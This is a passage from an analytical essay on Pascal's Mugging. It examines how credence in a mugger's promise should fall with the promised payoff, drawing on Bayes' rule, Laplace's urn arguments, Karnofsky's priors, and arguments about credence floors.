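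In their first model, half of all muggers deserve a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and half deserve 10⁻²⁰, but Pascal can't tell which is which and guesses at random. The average credence is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. A mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and promises enough days to make the offer worth 1.5 utils by that estimate. If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which are worth about 0.75 utils at the average credence, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which are worth about 7,500 utils, so he should plan to accept. Allowing for mistakes therefore makes Pascal turn away the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest. Even with the muggers who seem more honest, it protects him only from modest offers. He overestimates the value of their offers by a factor of only two, so he should still accept one he estimates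 to be worth 100 utils.

### Learning from broken promises

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* admits that a victim with a bad constant could do worse under a proportional penalty than under the other rules. But it argues that the victim learns each time the mugger fails to deliver, which shrinks the constant until he stops paying. Because his losses are therefore finite, the essay concludes that the constant's initial size doesn't matter.

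Suppose the constant a starts at $100, each broken promise halves it, and the mugger asks for $1 each time. After six losses, a is about $1.56, still above the price, so the victim pays again. After the seventh, it is about 78 cents and he stops, having lost $7. But if the mugger asks for just under $100, then just under $50, then just under $25, and so on, he can take almost $200 in total. With halving, the victim can lose at most twice the initial value of a, so if a starts at half of what he owns, he can lose practically everything.

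How much a broken promise lowers the victim's credence depends on why he doubted the promise, so halving is only one possibility. Another commenter on the LessWrong post imagined a game that may be impossible to win but that, if it is possible, pays out 99.99% of the time. Someone who starts with a 1% credence that the game is winnable will lower it to about one in a million after a single loss. At the other extreme, suppose Pascal's credence of one in 10 quadrillion comes from having watched about 10 quadrillion similar promises fail. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n failures, so it would take another 10 quadrillion failures to halve his credence.

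Failures can even raise the credence that the next mugger will deliver. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* imagines a perverse god who sends out many muggers and makes sure that exactly one of them delivers. If there are 100 muggers, the first deserves a credence of 1 in 100. After 50 have failed, the next deserves 1 in 50, and after 99 have failed, the last is certain to deliver. The essay treats this as a weak objection, because for every story in which the odds improve there is another in which they get worse. But a victim whose credences are evenly split between such stories would learn little from a failure, and the essay's defence works only if he learns a lot.

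Timing is a more serious problem. Bostrom's mugger promises to deliver the next day, so he can make any number of offers in one evening and leave before the first promise falls due. If a is $100, he can take nearly $100 for each offer. The victim could insist on seeing one promise kept before paying for another, but if the mugger says that tonight is the only chance, waiting means giving up offers that the victim values at $100 each.

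The essay makes this objection to credences that fall faster than proportionally. A mugger can make 100 billion tiny offers in a day, disappear, and return with offers half the size after the victim has halved his credences. The objection also applies to a proportional penalty. If the victim halves a, the mugger need only halve his price and make twice as many offers to take the same amount.

### The mugger's Boss

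Hiller and Hasan have their mugger multiply the promises all at once. Their Pascal has already put his credence in a promise of x days of bliss at 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)). The mugger asks what the whole deal is worth before he names a number. For that, Pascal needs to guess how likely each promise is, and he suggests a chance of 1/2ˣ that the mugger will promise x days. The expected value is then the sum of

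x / (2ˣ × 10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

over every x. Hiller and Hasan print a total of about 1 × 10⁻⁹ days. It is closer to 2 × 10⁻⁹, because the sum of x/2ˣ is 2 and x + 1,000 is close to 1,000 for all the terms that matter. Either way, Pascal keeps his wallet.

The mugger's Boss then says that if the mugger was going to promise x days, 2ˣ others like him will each silently promise the same. The mugger suggests that each of them is at least as likely to deliver as he is. This multiplies every term by 2ˣ and cancels the 2ˣ in the denominator, leaving x/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)). The terms now grow towards a millionth of a day instead of shrinking to zero, so the sum grows without bound. It passes one day after slightly more than a million terms.

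Pascal gives the Boss's story a credence of only 10⁻¹⁸. The mugger invites him to divide the sum by 10¹⁸, but the sum still diverges.

The same problem arises without an infinite sum. Suppose the mugger promises 84 days and has 2⁸⁴ friends who each promise the same. Even after the division by 10¹⁸, the package is worth about 1.5 days, which is more than the value of Pascal's wallet. The total promised is x × 2ˣ days, but Pascal's credence in each promise falls only in proportion to x. Like the mugger who asks for pennies, the Boss divides a gigantic promise into pieces that Pascal assesses one at a time.

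Pascal responds with a new function for promises that come with 2ˣ friends:

p(x) = 1/(10⁶ × (2ˣ + 1,000)).

Pascal says that the expected value, including the friends, is about 1 × 10⁻²⁵ days, after allowing for a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the story is true. These figures actually give about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ days. The printed figure is right to the nearest power of ten if Pascal keeps his earlier 10⁻¹⁸, or if he leaves out the friends. The difference doesn't affect his decision.

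The new function has a worse problem, which the dialogue doesn't mention. The function makes the sum finite only because Pascal expects large promises to be rare. Once the mugger has named x, the 2ˣ friends cancel the 2ˣ in Pascal's function, and the package is worth about x millionths of a day before Pascal accounts for his doubt about the whole story. If his credence in the story is 10⁻¹⁶, a promise of 2 × 10²² days from each friend is worth 2 days, and he should hand over his wallet. Replacing 2ˣ with 4ˣ wouldn't solve the problem, because the Boss could then recruit 8ˣ friends.

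### Pascal's four options

The mugger accuses Pascal of choosing the new function only because it lets him keep his wallet. He was content with the first one until he heard about the Boss. Pascal admits that he has no clear idea of what his credences should be, apart from wanting the sum to be finite, and concludes that he has four options:

1. His credence never falls below some level above zero. The mugger then promises enough to outweigh it.
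2. His credence starts low and falls at the same rate as the reward grows. The Boss can then turn the offer into something like the St Petersburg game.
3. His credence falls exponentially faster than the reward grows, and he changes the function whenever he hears about new powers. This avoids the infinite sum but is ad hoc.
4. He refuses to state any credences. This is ad hoc too, and he would have to wonder whether he can state credences about anything else.

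He starts to reach for his wallet, and only the many-muggers defence stops him.

The case against a proportional penalty is weaker than it looks. With one mugger, Pascal's first function makes the sum tiny. The sum diverges only if Pascal agrees that each of the 2ˣ friends is as believable as the mugger would have been alone, which the mugger says is "presumably" true but doesn't argue for.

The accusation in the third option is only partly fair. Pascal may change his credence when he learns something new, as the mugger granted earlier in the conversation. Pascal says that he would not have offered the first function if he had known about the Boss, since he had assumed that no other muggers were involved, and that is a good reason to reconsider. But he chose the replacement function because of the answer it gave, and he has no other reason to think that credence falls at that rate.

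### Penalising the total

Pascal could have kept his first function and applied it to the total number of days on offer, including those the friends promise. If that total is t, his credence that they will deliver it is 1/(10⁶ × (t + 1,000)), and the whole offer is worth less than a millionth of a day however many friends the Boss recruits. Using the total also solves the penny case, in which the mugger offers $10 for a penny and announces that he will do so 2,000 times. The total is then $20,000. With a = $1, the whole series is worth $1, so the victim refuses to pay $20 for it, whether in one payment or in 2,000.

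So his credence in one promise must depend on the others. He gives a single promise of $10 a credence of 1 in 10. If the mugger makes 2,000 such promises and will keep either all or none of them, he gives each one a credence of 1 in 20,000. That seems reasonable for a single mugger, who has to pay everything from the same funds and can easily add more promises.

If the mugger might keep some promises and break others, a low credence that he will pay the full total is not enough to keep the expected value low. Suppose the victim gives each of the 2,000 promises a 1 in 10 chance, independently. The chance that the mugger keeps all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, far below 1 in 20,000, but the victim still expects him to keep 200 of them and pay $2,000. To keep the expected value of the series at $1, the victim's average credence in the promises must be inversely proportional to their number.

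Even if the mugger doesn't announce the later offers, the victim must allow for them, because his credence now should equal the average of the credences he might have later, weighted by how likely he is to have each one. If a promise of $10 deserves a credence of 1 in 10 when it is the only one, and there is an even chance that 1,999 more will follow, it deserves only about 1 in 20 now. Someone who offers a stranger $10 for a penny probably intends to repeat the offer.

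How much the mugger can still take depends on why the total promised matters. Suppose it matters because he may not have enough money to pay it. The first promise has an expected value of $1. If the victim accepts a second, the mugger owes twice as much but is half as likely to pay, so the two promises together are still worth $1. The second adds nothing, so the victim pays only once.

Now suppose the total matters because extravagant promises are a sign of lying. Hearing the second promise then halves the victim's credence in the first, whether or not he accepts the second. He holds one promise worth 50 cents if he refuses and two worth $1 together if he accepts, so the second offer is worth 50 cents to him. Similarly, the third is worth 33 cents, and the kth is worth 1/k dollars. A mugger who asks for a penny each time gets 99 cents before the victim stops. One who charges just under what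 each offer is worth can take almost 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ... dollars, which grows without limit, though he would need about 270 million promises to take $20.

A single total is harder to justify for unconnected people. If ten strangers in ten towns make the same promise, each with separate funds, the tenth promise is no reason to believe the first less. A rule covering everyone's promises together would require a customer to trust his bank less whenever another bank opened. But if the victim keeps a separate total for each person, he can pay each of them up to a. With a = $1, a gang of 1,000 muggers who hide their connection and ask for 99 cents each will get $990 from him. If he knew that they shared funds, he would pay at most one of them.

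## What rates of fall beliefs and testimony support

A victim who sets his credences just low enough to keep his wallet can be accused of choosing them ad hoc. Hiller and Hasan's mugger made the same objection to Pascal's exponential penalty. The victim needs a reason to doubt large promises that doesn't depend on his wish to keep his wallet. It could come from what he knew before the mugger spoke, or from how honest and dishonest people choose what to promise. Bayes' rule combines the two.

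### Bayes' rule and the lottery

The *odds* on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1/5 means odds of 1 to 4. When someone reports the claim, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false).

The part in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*.

Suppose a lottery has 10,000 tickets and one winner. A reporter who is right 99% of the time announces that ticket 4,217 has won. The old odds on that ticket are 1 to 9,999, so it is tempting to think that a mistake is far more likely than a win. But that depends on what the reporter does when he is wrong. Suppose he then names one of the 9,999 losing tickets at random. If 4,217 has won, he names it with probability 0.99. If another ticket has won, he names 4,217 with probability 0.01/9,999, or about one in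 a million. The new odds are

(1/9,999) × 0.99 ÷ (0.01/9,999) = 99.

The ticket is now 99% likely to have won. The two 9,999s cancel, so the result would be the same with a million tickets. The ticket was very unlikely to win, but a random mistake was just as unlikely to land on it.

Now suppose that the reporter's brother holds ticket 4,217, and that the reporter names that ticket whenever he announces a false result. The chance of the report if 4,217 has lost is now 0.01, so the likelihood ratio is only 99. The new odds that the ticket won are 99/9,999, or 1 to 101, which is a chance of about 1%. With a million tickets, the chance would be about one in 10,000. The chance that the report is true therefore falls almost exactly in inverse proportion to the number of tickets.

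Steven Kaas gives an everyday case of the first kind in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). The odds against meeting a particular acquaintance in a foreign country may be billions to one, yet someone who does meet him quickly becomes nearly certain it is him, because hardly any stranger would look and talk exactly like him. A mugger's promise is more like the brother's ticket, because a liar has a reason to name a large number.

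### Honest and false promises

Let h be the victim's credence that the mugger is honest, meaning that he would keep whatever promise he makes, before he names a number. Let H(N) be the chance that an honest mugger promises N, and F(N) the chance that a dishonest one does. Bayes' rule gives

odds that he delivers N = h/(1 − h) × H(N)/F(N).

For small credences, odds and credence are almost equal. So N × p(N) stays bounded only if H(N)/F(N), the ratio of honest to false promises of size N, falls at least as fast as 1/N.

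As the promised payoff grows, the victim's credence falls only if honest promises become rarer faster than false ones do. Suppose honest promises become a thousand times rarer each time the payoff grows tenfold. If false promises also become a thousand times rarer, the victim's credence stays the same however much the mugger promises, as with the reporter who errs at random. If false promises become only a hundred times rarer, credence falls tenfold and the penalty is proportional. If they become only fifty times rarer, credence falls twentyfold, which is faster than proportional.

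The honest promises must also have a finite average. The expected value of paying before the mugger names a number can't exceed the ceiling, and here it is h times the average honest promise. The ceiling must therefore be at least

h × the average honest promise.

If H(N) falls only as 1/N², the average is infinite, and there is no ceiling however liars behave.

If the average honest promise is finite, calculating liars would make p(N), the victim's credence in a promise of N, inversely proportional to N. A liar who knows how his victims think will promise the N for which N × p(N) is highest, because he can charge the most for it. Once many liars do this, most promises of that size are false, so victims trust them less and the liars switch to other sizes. They stop switching once every size they use has the same expected value to the victim, and p(N) is then a/N. The constant a is about h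 times the average honest promise, where h is the share of muggers who are honest, and this is the lowest possible ceiling on N × p(N). If h is one in a million and honest muggers promise 1,000 utils on average, a is about a thousandth of a util.

This reason for a proportional penalty doesn't involve the victim's wallet. But it assumes that liars are skilled at lying, and it requires the victim to know something about the average size of honest promises, which depends heavily on the rare enormous ones.

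### What the request for a wallet reveals

Hiller and Hasan apply Bayes' rule to the mugging, treating the mugger's request for a wallet as evidence that he lacks great powers. They conclude that his testimony should not raise Pascal's credence in what he claims.

But if the request divides Pascal's credence in every large promise by a thousand, his credence still falls at the same rate as the promises grow, and the mugger can make up for the reduction by promising a thousand times more.

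Credence would fall faster if more powerful people were less likely to ask. This is plausible for money, since a man with 1,000 livres might want ten more, but a man with a billion would hardly notice them. If the chance of asking falls in proportion to wealth, so does the credence that someone who asks can pay N livres, even if every level of wealth is equally common. The argument is weaker for magicians, because a magician might want the wallet as a test of trust, and that motive doesn't obviously become less likely as his powers grow.

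### Laplace on promises of endless happiness

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the difference between the two lottery reporters against Pascal's wager in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He starts with an urn of 1,000 numbers and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten. The witness announces that number 79 was drawn. If he picks a wrong number at random when he lies, the probability that 79 came out is 9/10. If he has a stake in 79 and names it in one lie out of nine, the probability drops to 9/120, or 7.5%. Laplace adds that the stake also gives the witness more reason to tell the truth when 79 does come out. But even if he always did so, the probability would rise only to 10/121, about 8.3%.

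Laplace then replaces the numbers with 999 black balls and one white one. A liar who has seen a black ball can only announce a white one, so if the witness announces white, the probability that the ball was white is 9/1,008. With a million balls, it is 9/1,000,008. The probability is almost exactly inversely proportional to the number of balls.

He turns next to Pascal's argument, in a version by the Scottish mathematician John Craig. Witnesses declare that God has promised an infinity of happy lives to those who follow a certain rule. Unless the probability that they are right is infinitely small, following the rule has infinite expected value. Laplace compares them to a witness who announces the highest number in an urn of n numbers and has a great interest in announcing it. Let q be the probability that he lies, judged before he speaks, and suppose that half his lies name the highest number.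 Laplace states that the probability of his announcement is less than

1/(1 + nq/2).

The numbers in the urn stand for the happy lives that the witnesses might promise. As n becomes infinite, the probability becomes infinitely small. Laplace writes that "infinity would disappear" from the product of this probability and the number of lives, and he concludes that this destroys Pascal's argument.

So Laplace did anticipate the proportional penalty and a good reason for it. The highest number comes out only once in n draws, but liars name it half the time however large n is. He shows that the expected value is finite, though, and not that it is small. Multiplying his bound by n gives a limit of 2/q, or 20 happy lives when q is 1/10. Working out the probability exactly by his method gives

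(1 − q)/(1 − q + (n − 1)q/2),

and n times this approaches 2(1 − q)/q, or 18 lives. Most people would give up far more than a wallet for that. If the witness tells the truth only once in a million times, the limit is about two millionths of a life. For a life of 25,000 days, that is a twentieth of a day, and Bostrom's Pascal, whose wallet is worth a whole day, can keep it.

Laplace was discussing one infinite promise, and his urn doesn't give a complete rule for a mugger who can name any finite number. Half of a liar's false promises can be for the highest number in one urn, but F(N), the chance that a false promise is for N, can't be one half for every N because these chances must add up to 1.

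He also considers witnesses who agree. An urn holds 100 numbers, and two witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, both announce that number 2 was drawn. If they choose false numbers independently and at random when they lie, the probability that they are right is 2,079/2,080. But if both would name number 2 whenever they lied, the same calculation gives 63/360, or 17.5%. Similarly, a gang of muggers who vouch for each other's magic adds little support, since they would all tell the same lie.

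### Karnofsky's model

We can also treat a promise as a rough measurement. Holden Karnofsky does this in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), written for GiveWell, which rates charities by how much good they do per dollar. One of his examples is the website BeerAdvocate, which rates each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66, so a high score with less evidence behind it stays closer to the average. A beer with a single five-star review scores 3.78, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88.

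The same idea gives a formula for claims about the value of an action. Before hearing the claim, the victim has a *prior*, a spread of credence over possible values. Karnofsky uses a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the unit is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of what one's actions achieve. Someone now claims that an action is worth X, and the error in such claims is normal with variance v. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. The new estimate is the average of the prior mean and the claim, each weighted by one over its variance:

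(1 × 0 + (1/v) × X) ÷ (1 + 1/v) = X/(1 + v).

How the estimate changes as the claim grows depends on how v changes with X.

| Claim X | Estimate if v = 4 | Estimate if v = X | Estimate if v = X² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10⁶ | 200,000 | just under 1 | 0.000001 |

If v is fixed, the estimate grows in proportion to the claimed value X, so the mugger can get any sum by making a large enough claim. If v equals X, the estimate approaches 1. If v equals X², it peaks at ½ and then falls towards zero. Karnofsky chooses X², reasoning that the true value behind such a rough claim could easily be 0 or 2X. A threat to harm a hundred people then counts for less than a threat to harm one. He contrasts this with allowing a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless, which leaves it worth 0.0001X, an amount that still grows without limit.

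The prior is the same in all three columns, so the outcome depends on the choice of v. If the standard deviation of the error grew as X to the power 0.4 instead of in proportion to X, then v would be X to the power 0.8 and the estimate would again rise without limit, roughly as X to the power 0.2. A victim who relies on this model must defend a view about how errors grow for claims far larger than any he has checked.

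Rough claims deserve less weight under a normal prior, and *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (Vaeth, 2025) extends this idea to all symmetric *log-concave* priors, including the logistic and double-exponential distributions. The tails of these priors fall at least exponentially, so the result doesn't cover priors with fat tails.

A normal error is also a poor description of a mugger, who will probably deliver either X or nothing. With only those two possibilities, the victim's credence depends on how likely X was relative to 0 before the mugger spoke. Under Karnofsky's prior, the ratio of the two densities is e to the power −X²/2. This is about 2 × 10⁻²² for a claim of 10, and it falls far faster than 1/X as the claim grows. The normal prior is therefore enough by itself to justify refusing the mugger, so the victim needs a reason to accept that prior.

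### Is the prior too confident?

Kaas argues there is no such reason. His essay defends charities that try to prevent human extinction, and one of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, paid for it. He quotes Carl Shulman's point that vaccinations in poor countries appear to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending to save lives in rich ones. Under a normal prior, a result more than 4 standard deviations above the mean has a chance of one in tens of thousands, and a result more than 7 above has a chance of one in hundreds of billions. Kaas thinks such a prior would have all but ruled out things that have since happened.

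Karnofsky bases his prior on life experience, including how past claims of enormous value have turned out. Kaas answers that someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere may expect the first swan in the southern hemisphere to be white, but shouldn't put the chance of another colour at one in a million, because the two hemispheres may differ. Similarly, a thousand broken promises might justify a credence of about one in a thousand in another promise of the same kind, but they can't by themselves justify 10⁻¹⁸ for a promise a trillion times larger. A figure that low comes from the shape of the prior, which the broken promises hardly test.

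Kaas also suggests a way to find out how low someone's credence really is. Imagine a coin that always lands heads if the claim is true and is otherwise fair. Each head doubles the odds on the claim. Under a proportional penalty with a = 0.1, a promise of 10¹⁸ utils starts with a credence of 10⁻¹⁹ and needs 64 heads in a row to become more likely than not. Someone could honestly say that he would remain unconvinced until then. But a promise of a googolplex utils would need about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ heads. A victim who would be convinced after a hundred heads already has a credence of at least about 10⁻³⁰ in that promise, even if his formula gives a lower one.

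### Lognormal and power-law priors

Karnofsky says his analysis also works for *lognormal* distributions, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. In the comments on the post, Toby Ord replied that the right distribution for Pascal's mugging isn't lognormal. Karnofsky thought the lognormal was a more reasonable approximation than Ord allowed. But even if Karnofsky is right, a lognormal prior doesn't protect against the mugging in the same way.

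Let m = ln X be the logarithm of the claim. Suppose the logarithm of the true value has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error in the logarithm is normal with variance v. The earlier formula then applies to the logarithms. After the claim, the logarithm of the true value has mean m/(1 + v) and variance v/(1 + v). The mean of a lognormal quantity is e to the power of the mean of its logarithm plus half the variance, so the estimate is

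e^(m/(1 + v)) × e^(v/(2(1 + v))) = X^(1/(1 + v)) × e^(v/(2(1 + v))).

The second factor is always between 1 and 1.65, so the estimate grows as X raised to a power below 1. If v is 4, so that claims are typically wrong by a factor of about 7, the estimate is about 1.5 times the fifth root of X. This is a severe discount, but the estimate still grows without bound as X increases. Kaas points out that averaging the logarithms and then converting back to ordinary values leaves out the second factor and gives too low an answer.

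The mathematical note on GiveWell's site contains a related slip. It gives the mean of its lognormal noise as 1, but the noise as defined has a median of 1 and a mean of e^(v/2). Correcting this multiplies every claim by the same factor and leaves the power of X unchanged.

Now suppose the prior is a *power law*, so that the chance of a true value of at least T falls as T^(−α), above some minimum. Its density falls as T^(−α − 1). If t is ln T, the density of t falls as e^(−αt), because a small step in t corresponds to a step in T that is T times as large. The chance of the claim, given t, is proportional to e^(−(m − t)²/2v). Multiplying the two adds their exponents, and completing the square gives

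−αt − (m − t)²/2v = −(t − (m − αv))²/2v + a term without t.

After the claim, t is therefore normal with mean m − αv and variance v, as long as X is large enough for the minimum not to matter. The estimate is

e^(m − αv + v/2) = X × e^(−(α − ½)v).

The estimate grows in proportion to the claim X, whatever the size of the error. A larger v only makes the estimate a smaller fraction of X.

| Claim X | Normal prior, v = X² | Lognormal prior, v = 4 | Power-law prior, α = 1.5, v = 4 |
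|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 24 | 18,000 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 370 | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 5,900 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |

In a passage that Kaas quotes, Karnofsky says the crucial question is whether the prior probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He expects his main conclusions to hold for any reasonable prior that meets this condition. The power law in the table meets it, since its tail falls as 1/X^1.5, but the estimate is still proportional to the claim. The condition concerns only the victim's credences before anyone makes a claim.

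Under this prior, the estimate stays bounded only if errors also grow with the claim. If v is 4 ln X, for example, the estimate levels off at about five times the smallest possible value. A claim of 10¹² would then typically be wrong by a factor of about 37,000. Muggers may well be that unreliable, but this is a judgement about muggers and doesn't follow from the prior.

Data can't easily settle which prior is right. *On Priors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that many quantities once thought to follow power laws later turned out to be lognormal. Its author plotted published estimates of the cost of health programmes per year of healthy life saved, and found a roughly lognormal curve covering costs from about $1 to $10,000. No such survey covers the part of the distribution that includes a mugger's promise of 10¹⁸ utils.

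### Ignorance of scale

A victim might try to justify a proportional penalty by ignorance alone. Suppose he has no idea whether a mugger can deliver payoffs in the ones, millions or quadrillions. His credences then shouldn't depend on whether he counts happiness in days or in seconds, so a payoff between 1 and 10 should be as likely as one between 10 and 100. The probability density with this property is proportional to 1/N for a payoff of N.

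But there are infinitely many of these tenfold ranges. If each has the same positive probability, the total is infinite, and if each has probability zero, the total is zero, so no constant makes a prior proportional to 1/N add up to one.

Ignorance of the payoff's scale makes the victim's position worse. The victim could set a largest payoff M. If M is 10⁶⁰, each of the 60 tenfold ranges up to M gets a probability of 1/60, and the average payoff is about M/ln M, or 7 × 10⁵⁷. If honest muggers choose their promises this way, some promise is worth at least 7 × 10⁴¹ utils even when h is 10⁻¹⁶, because the ceiling on an offer is at least h times the average honest promise. A density that falls as 1/N² adds up to one without a largest payoff, but the average payoff is then infinite.

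A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't give him a proportional penalty either, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. 3↑↑↑3 is one of them, and as Kaas notes, a prior that favors simplicity gives it a probability far above 1/(3↑↑↑3). A commenter on *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* claimed that such a prior gives any statement involving a number N a probability of at most 1/N, which is roughly right for a number that someone has to write out in full. A million takes 20 binary digits, and halving the credence for each digit gives about one in a million.

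Hanson's proposal to penalise claims that someone can affect many people makes credence fall in proportion to the number affected. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that we would then start out almost certain that humanity can do nothing about global warming, because it affects so many future people.

### Limited resources

A mugger can't hand over money he doesn't have, so the victim's credence that the mugger will deliver N dollars should be no higher than their credence that the mugger owns N dollars. The victim can use records of wealth to check how fast this limit should fall as N grows.

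Suppose one stranger in 1,000 owns at least $1 million, and above this level the share of people owning at least N dollars falls as 1/N^1.5. One stranger in a million then owns at least $100 million, and one in a billion owns at least $10 billion. Even if rich muggers always kept their word, a promise of $1 million would be worth at most $1,000, a promise of $100 million at most $100, and a promise of $10 billion at most $10. The smallest promise is worth the most because credence falls faster than the payoff grows. If the victim also thinks only one rich mugger in 10,000 would pay up, the promise of $1 million is worth at most 10 cents.

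These figures assume that muggers are as rich as other strangers, though someone who asks for a wallet is probably poorer. The argument also applies to other goods, as long as the mugger has to draw on a limited stock of them. But suppose the victim has a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ that the mugger has unlimited power and will use it to keep any promise. Then the victim's credence that he will be paid can't fall below 10⁻¹⁶, however large the promise. The share of strangers rich enough to pay falls to 10⁻¹⁶ at about $460 trillion, so for larger promises the records of wealth no longer determine how far his credence can fall.

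## The possibility that the mugger can deliver any amount

Limited resources give no reason to doubt a magician who creates happiness from nothing. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues against Baumann that if the magician can produce 10¹⁸ happy days, it is hard to see why he couldn't produce 10³⁰. One commenter there adds that a cause doesn't have to be complicated to have vast effects. If our world is a computation, a fairly simple program that could interfere with other computations might change an enormous amount by flipping a few bits.

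On this view, the victim's credence falls as the promised payoff grows beyond what a rich or clever man could deliver, then levels off at his credence that the mugger can deliver any amount by magic.

### The effect of a floor

Let h now stand for the floor, and suppose that for promises of at least 2 utils

p(N) = 1/N² + h, with h = 10⁻¹⁶.

The offer is then worth 1/N + hN. As the promise grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases. A promise of 100 utils is worth a hundredth of a util, and a promise of 10⁸ utils is worth only 2 × 10⁻⁸, the minimum for any offer. The value then rises to a ten-thousandth of a util at 10¹² and just over 1 util at 10¹⁶. For any larger promise, handing over a wallet worth 1 util has positive net expected value. A promise of 10¹⁸ is worth 100 utils, as it was to Bostrom's Pascal.

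If a victim tested this rule on promises of up to a million utils, he would find that his credence fell as the inverse square of the promised amount and that larger offers were always worth less to him, but he would not detect the floor.

The mugger can get a payment of c by promising anything above c/h, whatever the falling part of p(N) looks like. Deciding that he overestimates tiny probabilities doesn't help the victim. Russell has Arnauld work out how far Pascal should mark down his estimates for this error, and the correction can be large but is always finite. If it divides the floor h by a million, the mugger only has to promise a million times as much.

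### Several accounts of the mugger

The victim may not have a single view of who the mugger is. Suppose he divides his credence among three accounts, and that hearing the promise doesn't change how he divides it:

- With a credence of just under 0.99, the mugger is a swindler of limited means, who delivers N with probability 1/N².
- With a credence of 0.01, he has unusual powers, but a proportional penalty applies to them, so he delivers N with probability 0.1/N.
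- With a credence of 10⁻¹², he is a magician who can produce any amount, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that he would keep any promise he made.

The victim's overall p(N) is the average of the three probabilities, weighted by his credence in each account. The table shows how many utils each account adds to the value of an offer.

| Promise N | Swindler | Penalised powers | Magician |
|---|---|---|---|
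| 10 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10⁶ | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10¹³ | 10⁻¹³ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.001 | 10,000 |

The most probable account contributes almost all of the offer's expected value when the promise is small, but as the promise grows, the account on which credence falls most slowly eventually contributes the most, however improbable it is. No contribution can be negative, so the total is at least as large as any one of them. The total therefore grows without limit if the contribution from any account with positive weight does.

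The mugging can succeed even if the probability has no floor. If the square-root rule, 10⁻⁶/√N, replaced the magician's fixed probability, his account would contribute 10⁻¹⁸ × √N utils, and a promise of more than about 10³⁶ utils would get the mugger the wallet.

Slight doubt about a penalty can therefore defeat it. Suppose a victim is 99.9999% sure that credence should fall in proportion to the payoff, and would otherwise give every promise a credence of 10⁻¹⁶. His overall credence never falls below 10⁻²², so a promise of a little over 10²² utils is enough to make him hand over his wallet. Hanson's leverage principle and the tactics of liars may provide good arguments for a proportional penalty, but those arguments could protect the wallet on their own only if they left no doubt at all.

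People reason in the same way about the value of the long-term future. Reflective Altruism's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes Yetter-Chappell's claim that "we only need one credible model entailing extremely high stakes" for the stakes to be high in expectation. It also contains the argument that a one in a trillion chance of the number of minds doubling with each fixed addition of energy would push the expected number of future minds far above 10⁵². The arithmetic is sound and works as it does in the table, but it assumes a positive credence in the extreme model and can't show that the model deserves one.

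The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes a parallel claim about theories of risk in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*. *Fanaticism* is the view that a sufficiently good outcome is worth pursuing at the expense of any guaranteed good, however small the chance of getting it. Its rivals include the view that we should ignore risks below, say, one in a trillion. According to the post, someone who is unsure which theory is right should expect the fanatical one to dominate. This argument requires a common scale for comparing the theories' verdicts, because they differ on what a gamble is worth. The mugger's victim already has such a scale, since the three accounts of the mugger differ on the facts but measure payoffs in the same utils, so he can average them.

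### Why the credence must be exactly zero

If the victim gives any fixed positive credence to the mugger's ability to deliver arbitrary amounts, a large enough promise will make the expected value of paying exceed the cost. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion therefore concludes that this credence must be zero.

If the mugger would keep every promise he made, then he would keep a promise of 10 utils, one of 10¹⁰⁰, and so on for every N. A claim can't be more probable than something it implies, so the victim's credence that the mugger would keep every promise can't exceed his credence that the mugger would keep a promise of N utils, for any N. If the second credence goes to zero as N grows, the first is smaller than every positive number, so it is zero.

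This zero applies to the claim that the mugger would keep any promise, which is stronger than the claim that he *could*. Bostrom's Pascal gave the magic powers a credence of 10⁻¹⁵. He could keep that credence and still refuse to hand over his wallet if he thought a magician would be less likely to honour larger promises. The probability of the magician honouring a promise of 10¹⁸ days could be at most 0.1%, and for 10³⁰ days, at most 10⁻¹⁵. But if the magician can produce any amount effortlessly, it isn't clear why he should be a trillion times less willing to keep the larger promise.

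The argument also compares credences that the victim holds at the same time. But p(N) is his credence after the mugger has named N, and an enormous number may be evidence that the mugger is lying. The victim could start with a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ that the mugger would keep any promise, and lower it when he hears the number. To justify keeping his wallet, he would have to divide that credence by at least 100 if the mugger promised 10¹⁸ utils, and by at least 10⁸⁴ if the mugger promised 10¹⁰⁰.

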